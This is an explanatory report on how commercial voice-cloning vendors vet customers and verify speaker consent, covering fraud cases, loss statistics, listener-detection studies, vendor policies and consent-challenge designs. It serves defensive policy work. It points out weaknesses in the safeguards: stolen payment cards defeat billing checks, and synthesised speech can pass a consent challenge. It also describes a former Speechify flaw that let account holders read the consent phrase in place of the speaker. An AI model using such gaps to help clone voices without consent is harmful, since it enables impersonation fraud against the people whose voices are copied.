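# Customer Screening and Use Restrictions in Commercial Voice Cloning

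## How voice cloning services work and how they are misused

Voice cloning software produces speech that sounds like a particular person saying words they never recorded. The synthetic voice is called a voice clone. Dubbing studios, call centres, audiobook producers and people who are losing their speech use voice clones, as do fraudsters. Many of these users rely on a vendor, a company that runs the cloning model on its own computers and sells access over the internet. Because the vendor runs the model, it can turn away a customer, refuse to clone a voice or block a script. How well these controls work depends a good deal on how a clone is made.

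### From a recording to a voice

Voice cloning builds on text-to-speech, software that reads written text aloud. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) describes the usual design, in which one module derives pronunciation, rhythm and emphasis from the text, an acoustic model predicts the features of the sound, and a vocoder turns that prediction into a waveform. By default, such a system speaks in a stock voice.

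Voice cloning adds a second input to text-to-speech, a recording of the person to copy. A neural network called the speaker encoder condenses the recording into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that stays roughly constant whatever the person says and differs from one person to the next. Individual numbers need not correspond to pitch or accent. Engineers train the encoder on many speakers until embeddings of the same person's recordings are close together and those of different people are far apart. The text-to-speech model then uses the embedding and the text to generate speech that resembles that person's voice. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, trace the method to systems that borrowed their encoders from speaker recognition and could mimic a new voice from a few seconds of audio. Some later models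 use a string of short audio codes instead of a single embedding, but the sample still only guides the output and does not change the model itself.

An instant clone needs one to two minutes of audio and is ready in seconds, according to Limebear's *Voice cloning API*, a guide from the vendor ElevenLabs, though it may struggle with unusual accents or a wide emotional range. For a professional clone, the vendor trains the model further on at least 30 minutes of one speaker's audio, preferably up to three hours, and the training takes three to six hours. Limebear describes the result as nearly indistinguishable from the original, though this is the vendor's own assessment. For a fraudster, the two types differ mainly in how easy the audio is to find. A minute of a private person's speech may well be on social media, but half an hour of clean audio is hard to find for anyone who is not a public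 figure.

Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. One person talks, and the software keeps the words but changes the voice to someone else's. If it runs fast enough, a caller can use another person's voice in a live conversation. Text-to-speech can come close to this speed. Limebear gives about 75 milliseconds of computing time for ElevenLabs' fastest model, before network delays. A text-to-speech vendor receives the script before any audio exists and can screen it then. In live conversion, the words arrive as sound and go out again almost at once, so the vendor would have to transcribe the call as it happened to screen them.

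### Speaker verification and its two errors

Embeddings have a second use, and several of the controls open to a vendor rest on it. Speaker verification is software that scores whether two recordings come from the same person. It computes an embedding for each recording, treats the two lists of numbers as arrows *a* and *b* in a space of several hundred dimensions, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

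c = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A score near 1 means that the arrows point in nearly the same direction. The system answers "same person" if the score is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. A false acceptance passes someone who should fail, and a false rejection fails someone who should pass. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and no threshold eliminates both. Researchers often summarize a system's performance by its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal.

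*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a benchmark of how people and software judge voice identity, tested eleven public speech models. Four of those trained to recognise speakers had equal error rates below 2%, and another had 12%. At a rate of 2%, a check would turn away 200 of 10,000 honest speakers and pass 200 of 10,000 attempts with the wrong voice. A vendor can set a stricter threshold to pass fewer wrong voices, but the check will then turn away more honest speakers. False matches also become more likely when the software compares one voice with a long list. If each comparison has an independent one in a thousand chance of a false match, a list of 1,000 voices will produce at least one false match for about 63% of innocent speakers.

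Cloned voices make speaker verification less reliable because cloning models are built to reproduce the same features that verification measures. Tang and Groh expect that a bank's voice login would probably accept clones of a customer, including some that a human listener would hear as a different person. Forensic laboratories have encountered a similar problem. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* describes speaker identification software whose performance drops substantially on cloned voices. A high score therefore shows that two recordings are similar by the software's measure, but either could still be a clone.

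### Hosted services and downloadable models

On a hosted service, the customer uploads a voice sample, receives an identifier for the new voice, and sends that identifier with each piece of text. The vendor generates the speech on its own computers, so it can see the account, the sample, every script and all of the output, although it may not keep them. According to Limebear, ElevenLabs offers enterprise customers a mode in which it retains no request data. Some customers are developers who build cloning into their own products, so the vendor does not always deal with the person who wants the clone. Limebear advises these developers to collect consent from their users themselves.

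An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run on their own computer. Users don't need an account, their activity isn't logged, and nobody can refuse them. Sharma and colleagues say people commonly run Coqui TTS and Tortoise-TTS this way, and they judge that recent open models offer top quality on local machines.

### What people do with clones

Voice cloning has varied legitimate uses, so a blunt restriction would hurt some users. Limebear describes Della Larsen, who learned in 2023 that she had the degenerative disease ALS and recorded herself reading 30 children's books for future grandchildren. Saving a voice before losing it to illness is called voice banking. Companies use clones to keep the same voice across phone menus and automated agents, and studios use them to dub actors into other languages in their own voices. Chess.com has put the voices of Magnus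 Carlsen and other well-known players into a coaching feature.

The family-emergency call is probably the most familiar misuse of voice cloning. The caller pretends to be a relative in sudden trouble who needs money at once. Senator Maggie Hassan cited several cases from New Hampshire in the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). In one, a New York man received a prison sentence in June 2025 for taking around $20,000 from three families, and a victim recalled "my son's voice full of terror". In the senator's account, the evidence that the voice was cloned is what the victims heard. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because frightened people can mistake a stranger's voice for their son's even when no software is involved.

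Criminals take larger sums per victim when they impersonate executives. Sharma and colleagues mention criminals who used synthetic executive voices to authorise transfers of more than $35 million. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), its annual account of complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists two public warnings about people posing as senior US officials in messages. The FBI also describes job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, generally to get inside a company's network.

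In a well-known case of political deception, a January 2024 robocall used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. As a smaller-scale example, Sharma and colleagues cite a high school athletic director who used a clone to fabricate racist remarks by the school's principal.

Unauthorised commercial use covers companies taking a performer's voice without permission, as well as advertisements in which a celebrity appears to endorse something. Sharma and colleagues argue that a famous actor can often get help from lawyers and platforms, while a little-known voice actor, whose recordings are just as easy to find, often cannot.

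Hutiri and colleagues, who reviewed 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023, also describe swatting, which fits none of the categories above. In swatting, a caller uses a synthetic voice to report a false emergency so that armed police storm a house or close a school. Because any synthetic voice will do, requiring proof of a speaker's consent would not prevent it. A vendor would have to spot a suspicious script or customer.

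### What the loss figures count

The FBI's figures on AI-related complaints are often cited in discussions of voice cloning, but they don't measure it. In 2025, 22,364 complaints carried the FBI's "AI Related" label, with losses of $893,346,472. The label applies to any complaint that contains a reference to AI. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the losses, or 71%. Some of those schemes used cloned celebrity voices, but many used AI to write chat messages, and a fake fund that only claimed to trade with AI would also count.

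Losses in the categories closest to voice cloning are far smaller. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to "distress" scams, the FBI's term for family-emergency calls. Businesses lost about $30 million to email compromise scams that involved AI in some way, a category that includes payment requests made with cloned voices but also machine-written emails. That is roughly 1% of the $3 billion lost to all email compromise scams.

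These numbers could easily be too low, because victims who never suspect a cloned voice will not mention AI. The FBI makes a similar argument about investment fraud, where total losses passed $8 billion but reported losses involving AI were much smaller. It takes this gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may be right, but the gap could also exist because most of those frauds used no AI.

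The second figure comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which received more than 1 million reports of impostor scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, up nearly 20% in a year (FTC, 2026). This total covers all impostors, whether they used text, email, phone, social media or search results. Business impersonators account for nearly $1 billion of the losses and government impersonators for about $920 million, but the FTC gives no separate figure for cloned voices. Reports of government impostors rose by 40%, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls, which involve no voice. Adding the two agencies' totals together could also count some victims twice, because one victim can report to both. Nobody has a good estimate of what voice clones cost, and the FBI's $5 million and $893 million are too far apart to serve as useful bounds.

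### Whether listeners can tell

Vendors would bear less responsibility for misuse if people could tell cloned voices from real ones. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested this ability most directly in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They made ElevenLabs instant clones of 220 speakers, each from two recorded responses, and recruited 604 listeners in two groups.

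The first group heard pairs of clips, without being told that some voices were artificial, and judged whether the same person was speaking. The median listener answered "same person" for 83% of pairs containing a real clip and a clone of the same speaker, 100% of pairs containing two real clips of one speaker, and 11% of pairs containing two different people with similar voices. The second group heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They were right about 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%, and a fifth of them did no better than guessing on the clones. Listeners did somewhat better with longer clips and unscripted speech, so Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. They also note that their listeners were concentrating on the voice, which people on an ordinary phone call may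 not be.

VIPBench is newer and much larger, with 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on recordings of 100 public figures. The clones came from another vendor's system, Cartesia Sonic 3. When listeners compared a clone with a genuine clip of the person it copied, they judged the speakers to be different people in 41% of responses. That was only ten percentage points above the baseline, since listeners also answered "different" in 31% of responses when they heard two real recordings of one speaker from different occasions. This baseline error rate is probably higher than in the earlier study because Tang and Groh used separate interviews and podcasts, while Barrington and colleagues had each speaker record every answer through the same web application.

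*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used scam scripts, which brings the test closer to real fraud. Its 22 listeners classified 16 clips and got 37.5% right, below the 50% expected from guessing. However, the artificial voices were stock voices, and the clips came from only two human and two synthetic speakers, so the score may depend heavily on those four voices.

In family-emergency calls, the victim knows the voice being cloned. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that people have detailed and robust memories of the voices of partners and friends, and that a clone that fools strangers may be less convincing to people who know the speaker. VIPBench does not settle whether this is true, because its listeners failed to identify the speaker in 78% of trials. Even a parent hears little of the voice when the caller sobs for ten seconds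 and then hands the phone to a "lawyer". Training does not look like a quick remedy. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a short course changed listeners' brain responses to artificial speech but did not make their answers more accurate.

### Where a vendor can step in

Fraudulent and honest orders go through the same steps. When a customer opens an account and pays, the vendor can ask who they are and what they want the service for. When the customer uploads a voice sample, the vendor can ask for a sign that the speaker agreed, from a ticked box to a phrase the speaker must read aloud, and can compare the sample with a list of voices it refuses to clone. The customer then sends a script, which the vendor can screen for content such as a plea for bail money. As the model generates the audio, the vendor can record which account requested it and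 add a watermark, an inaudible signal that a matching detector can find later.

After that, the vendor can no longer control the clip. It can still trace the clip if someone complains, and close the account, but by then the call has usually taken place. Intervening at the earlier steps therefore does more to protect potential victims, but it is also where honest customers notice delays. A professional clone takes hours to train, which leaves time for a person to review a doubtful case, but an instant clone is ready in seconds, so any human review makes the customer wait.

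## Checking who the customer is

When someone signs up, the vendor has no voice sample or script to examine, so at first it can only vet the customer, which means checking who they are, what they want the service for, or both. Microsoft may take weeks to approve an applicant, but most vendors seem to ask for little. In letters to four voice companies, published by the Joint Economic Committee in April 2026, Senator Hassan noted that most of the firms Consumer Reports had examined did little to learn their customers' true identities.

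### From an email address to a human reviewer

The lightest check is to have the customer click a link sent to their email address, which takes a minute and costs the vendor almost nothing. If the customer later abuses the service, the vendor has that address and perhaps a record of where they logged in from, but these may not identify the person. One person can also open dozens of accounts. sysdesign-wiki's *ElevenLabs* quotes a May 2026 disclosure that ElevenLabs was blocking 2,000 users a day from abusing its free tier. Free accounts can't clone voices, so most of these users probably wanted free credits, but the figure gives an idea of how easy it is to open new accounts.

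A payment card adds a billing record and links the customer to a bank that knows who they are. ElevenLabs moved to this level after a scandal in early 2023. Users of the message board 4chan had posted clips of cloned celebrity voices reading hateful text, and the company said it was considering requiring payment details or full identity checks, according to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse*. ElevenLabs later said that only users who had verified their accounts with billing details could clone voices.

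The fee can't deter many fraudsters. Fora Soft (2026), a software company that checked ElevenLabs' prices in November, lists instant cloning from $6 a month and professional cloning from $22. The billing record would have been a greater risk to the New York man in Senator Hassan's example, who took around $20,000, because police can use it to trace a cardholder through the bank. A stolen card removes most of that risk, since a successful charge shows only that the bank approved it. Requiring a card also excludes honest customers who don't have one.

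The vendor checks a telephone number by texting a code, which the customer types in. This is cheap and quick for both. Police can ask the phone company for the subscriber's name, but this helps only if the company recorded the real name. A fraudster can also rent a number for the few minutes it takes to receive a code. The check is probably most useful for slowing people who open accounts in bulk.

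For an identity document check, the customer photographs a passport or driving licence and often takes a selfie for comparison. The vendor usually pays a specialist firm for each check. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, uses Persona. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it occasionally asks users for government identification and can't make exceptions. Neither company's check is specific to voice cloning. If the document is genuine, investigators get a legal name. But it may be forged, stolen, or belong to someone who was paid a small sum to pose for the selfie.

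To verify an organisation, the vendor looks it up in a company register, confirms that it controls its web domain and speaks to someone who works there. This takes staff time on both sides, but it gives the vendor a business that it can hold to a contract. Shell companies can pass this check, and so can real companies with a dishonest employee. In the second case, the vendor may be able to identify the company but not the employee. ElevenLabs' *ElevenAPI Terms* (2026) partly address this for customers who use its API, which lets other software send requests to its service. These customers must issue separate credentials for separate applications and users, and may not share them outside the organisation.

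At the strictest level, a person reviews what the customer intends to do, which the lighter checks don't address. Review is slow. SRILAKSHMI C (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, wrote that approval for the company's custom avatars and voices typically takes one to two weeks and sometimes longer. Reviewers rely mostly on the applicant's own description, and an applicant can lie or change plans later. The description is still useful if abuse occurs. If a customer approved for museum guides starts making debt-collection calls, the vendor can close the account for breaking the agreement without having to prove fraud.

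Reselling accounts weakens all of these checks, because each one concerns the person who signed up. Someone who buys a verified account gets its verified status, whether the seller showed a card or a passport. The obvious remedy is to repeat the check. Under Microsoft's *Limited Access* policy, for example, the company may require customers to verify their registration details again.

### What vendors ask for in late 2026

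ElevenLabs sells voice cloning as a self-service product, so a customer with a payment card can start within minutes. ElevenLabs' *Safety* says that the company vets customers at sign-up but doesn't explain how. The company aims to "maximize friction for bad actors" without inconveniencing legitimate users, and it concedes that its safeguards sometimes block legitimate users or miss bad actors. Professional clones require an extra check of the speaker's voice.

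xAI, the developer of the Grok models, offers even easier access on paper. According to xAI's *Custom Voices*, a team can make up to 30 clones free of charge in the company's web console, and only enterprise customers can create them through the API. The documentation describes no identity or consent check, although the console itself may include one. xAI offers the feature only in the United States and excludes Illinois. It gives no reason, but Illinois has a strict biometric privacy law under which people can sue companies over the use of their voiceprints.

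Microsoft has required approval for Custom Neural Voice since its release in 2021, when VentureBeat reported that customers had to apply. Only customers who work directly with a Microsoft account team are eligible. They register their intended uses and may use each voice only for those Microsoft approves. They must also tell listeners that the voice is synthetic and give them a way to report problems.

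Microsoft has kept these rules as cloning has become faster. Its *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) describes a model that clones a voice instantly from 5 to 60 seconds of audio, but customers still have to apply for access and upload a recorded consent statement. *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) repeats the approval requirement for companies that want a custom voice for their automated phone agents. A vendor can therefore offer instant cloning even with a slow approval process, as long as it approves each customer once and not every clone.

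Google's documentation is less clear about whether customers need approval. Google Cloud's *Voice cloning*, last updated in September 2025, described the feature as "currently restricted access" and told customers to request it. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3*, the guide to the same feature, describes recording a fixed consent statement but doesn't mention an application. Google may have dropped the approval requirement, or it may just have left it out of the guide.

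OpenAI was more hesitant than any of these vendors. In March 2024 it previewed Voice Engine, a model that could copy a voice from a 15-second sample, but gave only a small group of partners access. The partners agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent and to obtain the speaker's "explicit and informed consent", according to techyes' *Openai voice generation ai model*. A year later, Biometric Update reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were still holding back a wider release for fear of misuse.

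OpenAI has since released Custom Voices, which it limits to "eligible customers". In late 2026, organisations still had to go through OpenAI's sales team before they could clone a voice from a recording. An approved organisation can make up to 20 voices, and the speaker must read a consent phrase for each one. OpenAI's documentation doesn't define eligibility, so a small company can't easily tell whether it is worth applying.

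All of OpenAI's API customers, however, can create a voice from a written description, such as a warm adult voice with an American accent. This requires no approval because there is no recording to copy. OpenAI forbids customers from requesting a named person's voice or a child's voice, and each organisation can save up to 100 described voices. This division lets OpenAI apply its strictest vetting to the customers most able to impersonate a particular person, but it does little against swatting and other abuses that don't require a particular person's voice.

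The companies' businesses probably explain some of these differences. Microsoft and OpenAI sell many other products, so they lose little when they turn away a hobbyist. ElevenLabs depends much more on selling voices, and most of its small customers would go elsewhere if they had to wait two weeks for a $6 plan.

### Why a verified customer can still impersonate someone

An identity check establishes who holds the account, but not whose voice is in the recordings they upload. A man who verifies his identity with a genuine passport can still upload a recording of his employer, and the request will look ordinary to the vendor.

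The Biden robocall illustrates the gap. Senator Hassan's letters cite an NBC News report in which a New Orleans magician said that a Democratic operative had paid him to make it. The magician could presumably have passed an identity check under his own name. A check would have helped investigators afterwards to find him, and through him the man who paid. The person who carried out the calls later faced criminal charges and a $6 million fine.

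Vetting therefore works mainly through deterrence. Customers who have given their real names know that a complaint could be traced to them. ElevenLabs says in *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) that it has designed its systems to trace audio to the account that created it. That identifies the offender only if the account details are genuine. If the customer signed up with a stolen card, investigators will find the card's owner, who is another victim. Deterrence also depends on whether the police can reach the offender. Senator Hassan describes much of this fraud as the work of foreign criminal networks, whose members may have little to fear from an American vendor's records.

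Checking identity documents can prevent some repeat offences, which is probably the best argument for doing it. A banned user can return with a new email address in a minute, but will find it harder to produce a second passport. Senator Hassan asked ElevenLabs how it keeps banned users from coming back. A vendor can enforce a ban without keeping the passport image by storing a scrambled code computed from the document number and comparing it with the codes of later applicants.

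Strict checks also turn away honest customers, and the rarer fraudsters are, the more honest customers a vendor loses for each fraudster it stops. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 100 of them intend fraud, and a document check stops 80 of those. If 5% of the honest applicants fail the check or give up, the vendor loses 4,995 of them, or about 62 for every fraudster stopped. If 1,000 applicants intended fraud and the check worked equally well, the vendor would lose about six honest customers per fraudster stopped. These figures are invented, but the comparison holds for any check that loses a fixed share of honest people. This suggests vendors should reserve strict checks for customers who are more likely to commit fraud or could do more damage.

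### Customers who resell the service

Vetting is harder when the vendor's customer is another business with users of its own. A call-centre platform might pass every check and then let thousands of companies make voices through its account. The vendor has detailed records only for the platform, and the person who uploads a voice sample may have given the platform no more than an email address.

ElevenLabs' *OEM Terms* (2025), the company's standard contract for resellers, handle customer checks mainly by making the reseller responsible for its end users. Only businesses on the larger plans may resell, and they may not supply other resellers. They need written permission to sell to government bodies. Each end user must accept restrictions at least as strict as ElevenLabs' own, but can do so by ticking a box online. The reseller is liable for its users' violations and must cover ElevenLabs'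 losses from legal claims over them. In some circumstances, ElevenLabs can suspend a single end user without cutting off the reseller's whole platform.

Enforcement is light compared with the list of duties. ElevenLabs can inspect a reseller's records once a year with ten business days' notice, and more often if it finds serious violations. Inspections could eventually expose a careless platform, but a scam may be over in an afternoon. The API terms also require customers to authenticate their users, which in context means controlling who can log in and which voices they can use. Neither set of terms expressly requires the reseller to find out who its users really are.

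A vendor could close much of this gap by requiring the reseller to attach a separate identifier to each end user's requests. Without knowing users' names, the vendor could notice that one had uploaded 40 different voices in a day, block that user and ask the reseller to identify them. A simpler option is to let the reseller's users generate speech but not upload voice samples. That prevents most impersonation, but it also rules out products that let users clone their own voices.

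### A policy for three customers

A provider can combine these measures into a tiered policy that requires more evidence from customers who want to do more with the service. The table shows how one such policy would apply to a hobbyist, an audiobook publisher and a call-centre platform that resells the service.

| Customer | What the customer must show | What the customer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | A payment card and a telephone number | Make a few instant clones of their own voice on the vendor's website, with a monthly limit on output |
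| Audiobook publisher | Company registration, a named employee who is responsible for the account, and agreements with its narrators | Make professional clones of those narrators and generate long recordings |
| Call-centre platform | The same company checks, plus a human review of its business, its own customer vetting and its procedure for complaints | Offer stock voices at once; offer clones under a separate identifier for each end user, once the speaker has consented |

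The hobbyist doesn't have to show a passport because the account can do limited damage and the consent step should catch most attempts to clone someone else's voice without permission. If the hobbyist wants to clone a grandparent's voice, the grandparent completes the consent step. The provider could reasonably ask for an identity document if the hobbyist requests much higher limits or fails the consent step several times.

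The publisher is unlikely to make scam calls, but it might keep using a narrator's voice after the contract ends. The vendor therefore needs to know which narrators have agreed and for how long. It doesn't need to review every book. The publisher could add a narrator by uploading a new agreement and having that person complete the consent step, without the vendor reviewing the company again.

The platform gets the closest review because one mistake there could expose the vendor to thousands of unknown users. The vendor might start with a low limit on new clones and raise it after several months without serious complaints. The platform should also have someone on duty who can quickly suspend an end user, because live telephone calls leave little time to intervene.

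### Legal duties to identify users

China has gone furthest in making identity checks compulsory. Its rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, took effect in January 2023. Providers must verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile number, an identity card number or a company's registration code, and may not let unverified users publish content through the service. A mobile number can count as proof of identity because Chinese phone companies must register subscribers under their real names. The same rule would achieve much less in a country without such registration.

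The Chinese rules treat the speaker's consent separately from the customer's identity. A provider that offers voice editing must prompt the user to inform the person whose voice it is and to obtain that person's specific consent. This appears to leave most of the responsibility to the user, and is closer to self-attestation than to a spoken consent check. A vendor could comply by verifying the customer's identity and giving this prompt, yet still produce an unauthorised clone.

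The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic audio and disclose deepfakes, but it doesn't require voice cloning vendors to identify their customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud-computing companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal covered rented computing power, so a voice cloning vendor would more likely have been the customer than the company doing the checking.

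A more recent US bill, the AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026, would make it a crime to use a digital impersonation to defraud someone, with up to three years in prison. It would also set up a working group on best practices for detecting and tracing such impersonations, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. The article mentions no duty to identify customers. If the working group recommended identity checks, vendors would not have to adopt them, but might do so to show that they had taken reasonable care.

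### Privacy, anonymity and small users

The privacy objection is especially serious for voice cloning because the vendor already holds recordings of people's voices. If it also collects passports and selfies to prevent impersonation, a single breach could give criminals most of what they need to impersonate its customers. EU data protection law also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, which makes it hard to justify demanding a passport from every hobbyist.

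Vendors can have another company hold the documents. Anthropic, for example, says that Persona collects and keeps the identity images, that Anthropic staff can view them when necessary, such as to review an appeal, and that it doesn't use identity data to train models. This arrangement keeps passports and voice recordings in separate places, but some risk remains because a firm that verifies people for many companies is an attractive target. Short retention periods would probably protect customers more than any promise about how their data is used.

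Some people have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a whistleblower who wants to disguise their voice or someone hiding from a violent former partner. Most of them don't need to sound like another real person, so a vendor can offer them stock or described voices and ask few questions. Satirists are harder to accommodate. A comedian who mocks a head of state may need that particular voice and may have the most to lose if a government obtains the vendor's records. There is no good way to handle this case under a tiered policy, except perhaps to let a trusted publisher or broadcaster hold the account.

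Small users may suffer most from approval-only access. A person with ALS who wants to save their voice can't become a managed Microsoft customer just by filling in a form, and someone whose speech is deteriorating may not be able to wait two weeks. People without a current passport or a bank card face similar trouble. When Anthropic introduced identity checks, Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicted frustrated users, lost customers and disputes over the fairness of appeals. Vendors could reduce these problems by accepting other evidence, such as a letter from a speech therapist, and by letting hospitals and charities vouch for the people they help. Vendor staff would still have to read the letters, which is hard to fund from a $6 subscription.

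## Verifying that the speaker has consented

Even a well-vetted customer can upload someone else's voice, so the vendor has to find out whether the speaker agreed to the clone. Some vendors accept the customer's assurance that the speaker did. Others require the speaker to read a newly issued phrase aloud and compare that recording with the uploaded sample.

### The customer's word

Self-attestation is the user's unverified statement that they have the right to clone a voice. ElevenLabs' customer guide, *Instant Voice Cloning*, tells users to name the clone, confirm that they have the "right and consent" to make it, and click save. A fraudster can do this as quickly as anyone else, though ElevenLabs can at least ban the customer if the statement turns out to be false.

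Asking customers for more detail about a speaker's consent doesn't help if nobody checks it. Until September 2026, developers using the API of Speechify, a text-to-speech company, could establish consent by sending the speaker's name and email address. In July, the Consumer Federation of America complained that Speechify's self-certification gave people no meaningful protection against unauthorised cloning.

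A written agreement is better evidence in one respect, because it can set out which uses the speaker accepts and for how long. But a vendor can't tell from a PDF whether the person who signed it is the person in the recording. Customers of BeyondWords, which turns publishers' articles into audio, can submit a link to a consent document with a short note. The sample note in BeyondWords' *Create speaker verification* reads "Verified by legal team".

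### Recordings and fixed statements

A vendor can instead make the speaker record something through a microphone on its website. This stops customers from uploading a clip they found online. It doesn't show who was talking, or whether they knew what the recording was for.

A fixed spoken statement deals with the second of these problems. OpenAI publishes a consent phrase in 16 languages, in which the speaker says they own the voice and lets OpenAI build a synthetic model from it. OpenAI rejects the recording if any of the words differ or if the voice doesn't match the sample. The phrase doesn't name the customer or the purpose, and a customer can reuse one consent recording for several attempts at a voice. Microsoft has the speaker name themselves and the company that will use the voice, which makes it clear whom the consent is for.

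Descript, which sells audio and video editing software, accepts a statement recorded in its app or uploaded as a file. The statement must be in English even if the clone will speak another language, so some people may be reading a legal declaration they don't understand. Descript tells users that their delivery will affect how the clone sounds, because it builds the clone from this recording. Anyone who reads the statement in their own voice therefore gets a clone of their own voice, and there is no separate sample to compare.

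Descript once used a longer statement in which the speaker acknowledged that the account's owner, and anyone the owner shared access with, could generate speech in the speaker's voice.

Because a fixed consent statement always uses the same words, the vendor can't tell from the words alone whether the speaker recorded it today or last year for a different customer.

### A phrase the speaker has never seen

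A consent challenge solves this with a phrase that the vendor issues on the spot. Speechify now requires one for every new clone made through its API, and its developer guide, *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, covers the procedure in detail.

When the speaker is ready, the customer's software sends Speechify the speaker's full name and gets back a phrase and an identifier. The phrase works once, only for that customer, and expires soon. The speaker reads it aloud, and the customer's software submits the reading, which Speechify's *Create Voice* limits to 5 to 30 seconds, along with a separate voice sample of 10 to 30 seconds. Speechify transcribes the reading, checks the transcript against the phrase, and uses speaker verification to compare the reading with the sample. If both checks succeed, it makes the clone. It keeps the reading and the name as evidence, according to Speechify's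 *Voice cloning consent*.

Speechify returns a separate error for each kind of failure:

- `consent_phrase_mismatch` means that the speaker misread the phrase and should try again.
- `consent_speaker_mismatch` means that the reading and the sample come from different voices, so rereading won't help.
- `consent_recording_unusable` covers silence, too little speech and files that the software can't open.
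- `consent_verification_required` goes to customers whose software still sends the old name-and-email form.

A refused request uses up the phrase, so Speechify tells developers to use a new one for every retry. The separate errors are mainly meant to help honest developers, but they could also help the vendor look for abuse. People often misread sentences, but an account with several speaker mismatches in one day probably warrants human review. None of the listed errors concerns synthetic or replayed speech.

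The comparison of voices is newer than the challenge. According to Speechify's API notice of August 2026, an account holder could previously pass by reading the phrase in the speaker's place. The error code for a speaker mismatch already existed, but Speechify's system had never returned it. Anyone auditing a vendor should therefore test the check with two consenting colleagues rather than rely on the documentation.

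Speechify switched off the old form on 23 September 2026, with much less than its usual 12 months' notice, because it considered cloning without a check "a safety liability". Clones made before that date still work, although many are backed by only a name and an email address. The new procedure no longer collects an email address, so Speechify has no obvious way to contact the speaker. Speechify also receives the reading as a file from the customer's software, so it can't observe the recording being made. It refuses to clone voices in some jurisdictions, but it judges location by the request's IP address, which often belongs to the developer's server rather than the speaker's phone.

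### How other vendors run the check

ElevenLabs calls its version Voice CAPTCHA, after the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The user has ten seconds to read a prompt aloud, and ElevenLabs compares the voice with the uploaded audio. A user who fails can try four more times. After that, they can wait 24 hours or contact support, according to ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice*.

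Voice CAPTCHA clearly covers professional clones, but ElevenLabs' pages are inconsistent about instant ones. The instant cloning guide includes only the tick-box confirmation. Elsewhere, ElevenLabs states that both types include voice verification, and in March 2026 it fixed a font problem in an "instant voice cloning captcha". The company most likely now applies the check to at least some instant clones, but customers can't tell from these pages when to expect it.

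Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, are more open about a similar gap. They work for PatientDesk AI, which sells a Turkish text-to-speech service. For a professional clone, the speaker has 15 minutes to read a random sentence in the browser. The company draws the sentence from about three million combinations, and its service refuses to synthesise any sentence that is awaiting a reading. Other vendors could copy this simple precaution, though it has no effect on speech from anyone else's software. Instant clones have no live check, and "only the user's statement of consent stands in the way of misuse". The company plans to add a live check for them. Private individuals would have gained more if it had started with instant clones, since these need so little audio.

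A random sentence shows that the reading is recent, but unlike a fixed statement of consent, it may leave the speaker unaware that they are agreeing to anything. *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, combines the two. Its demonstration, called a voice consent gate, uses a language model to write two new sentences for each speaker. One states consent and names the cloning model, so the speaker at least has a chance to ask why they are saying it. The other adds a variety of speech sounds. If the software recognises the right words, it clones the voice from that same recording.

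Resemble AI's current procedure is harder to establish. Its chief executive, Zohaib Ahmed, told a US Senate subcommittee that customers must supply a consent line in the same voice as the clone, which he described as one of the company's early guardrails (Ahmed, 2024). In *Our Commitment to Consent*, Ahmed (2024) added that Resemble built a speaker verification model to match the consenting person to the voice data. The company has since changed how customers create voices, and its announcement, *Upgraded voice flow and deprecation of legacy voices* (Resemble AI, 2026), does not mention consent.

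| Vendor | What the speaker reads | Is the reading compared with a sample? | Clones covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify API | New phrase | Yes | All new clones |
| ElevenLabs | New prompt, within ten seconds | Yes | Professional, and apparently some instant |
| PatientDesk AI (Alania-2) | Random sentence, within 15 minutes | Yes | Professional only |
| Hugging Face demonstration | New consent sentence and a neutral one | No need, as the reading is the sample | All |
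| Descript | Fixed statement in English | No need, as the reading is the sample | All |
| OpenAI | Fixed statement in one of 16 languages | Yes | All clones made from recordings |
| Resemble AI, as of 2024 | Consent line | Yes | All |

### Replayed and synthetic speech

Asking the speaker to read a new phrase stops most replayed recordings, because an impostor is unlikely to have a recording of those words. A vendor that uses a fixed statement has more reason to add replay detection, which looks for the traces that a loudspeaker and a second room leave in the sound. A consent challenge does not prevent an impostor from using software to generate the phrase in the speaker's voice after the vendor issues it. Hugging Face acknowledges this limit in its demonstration.

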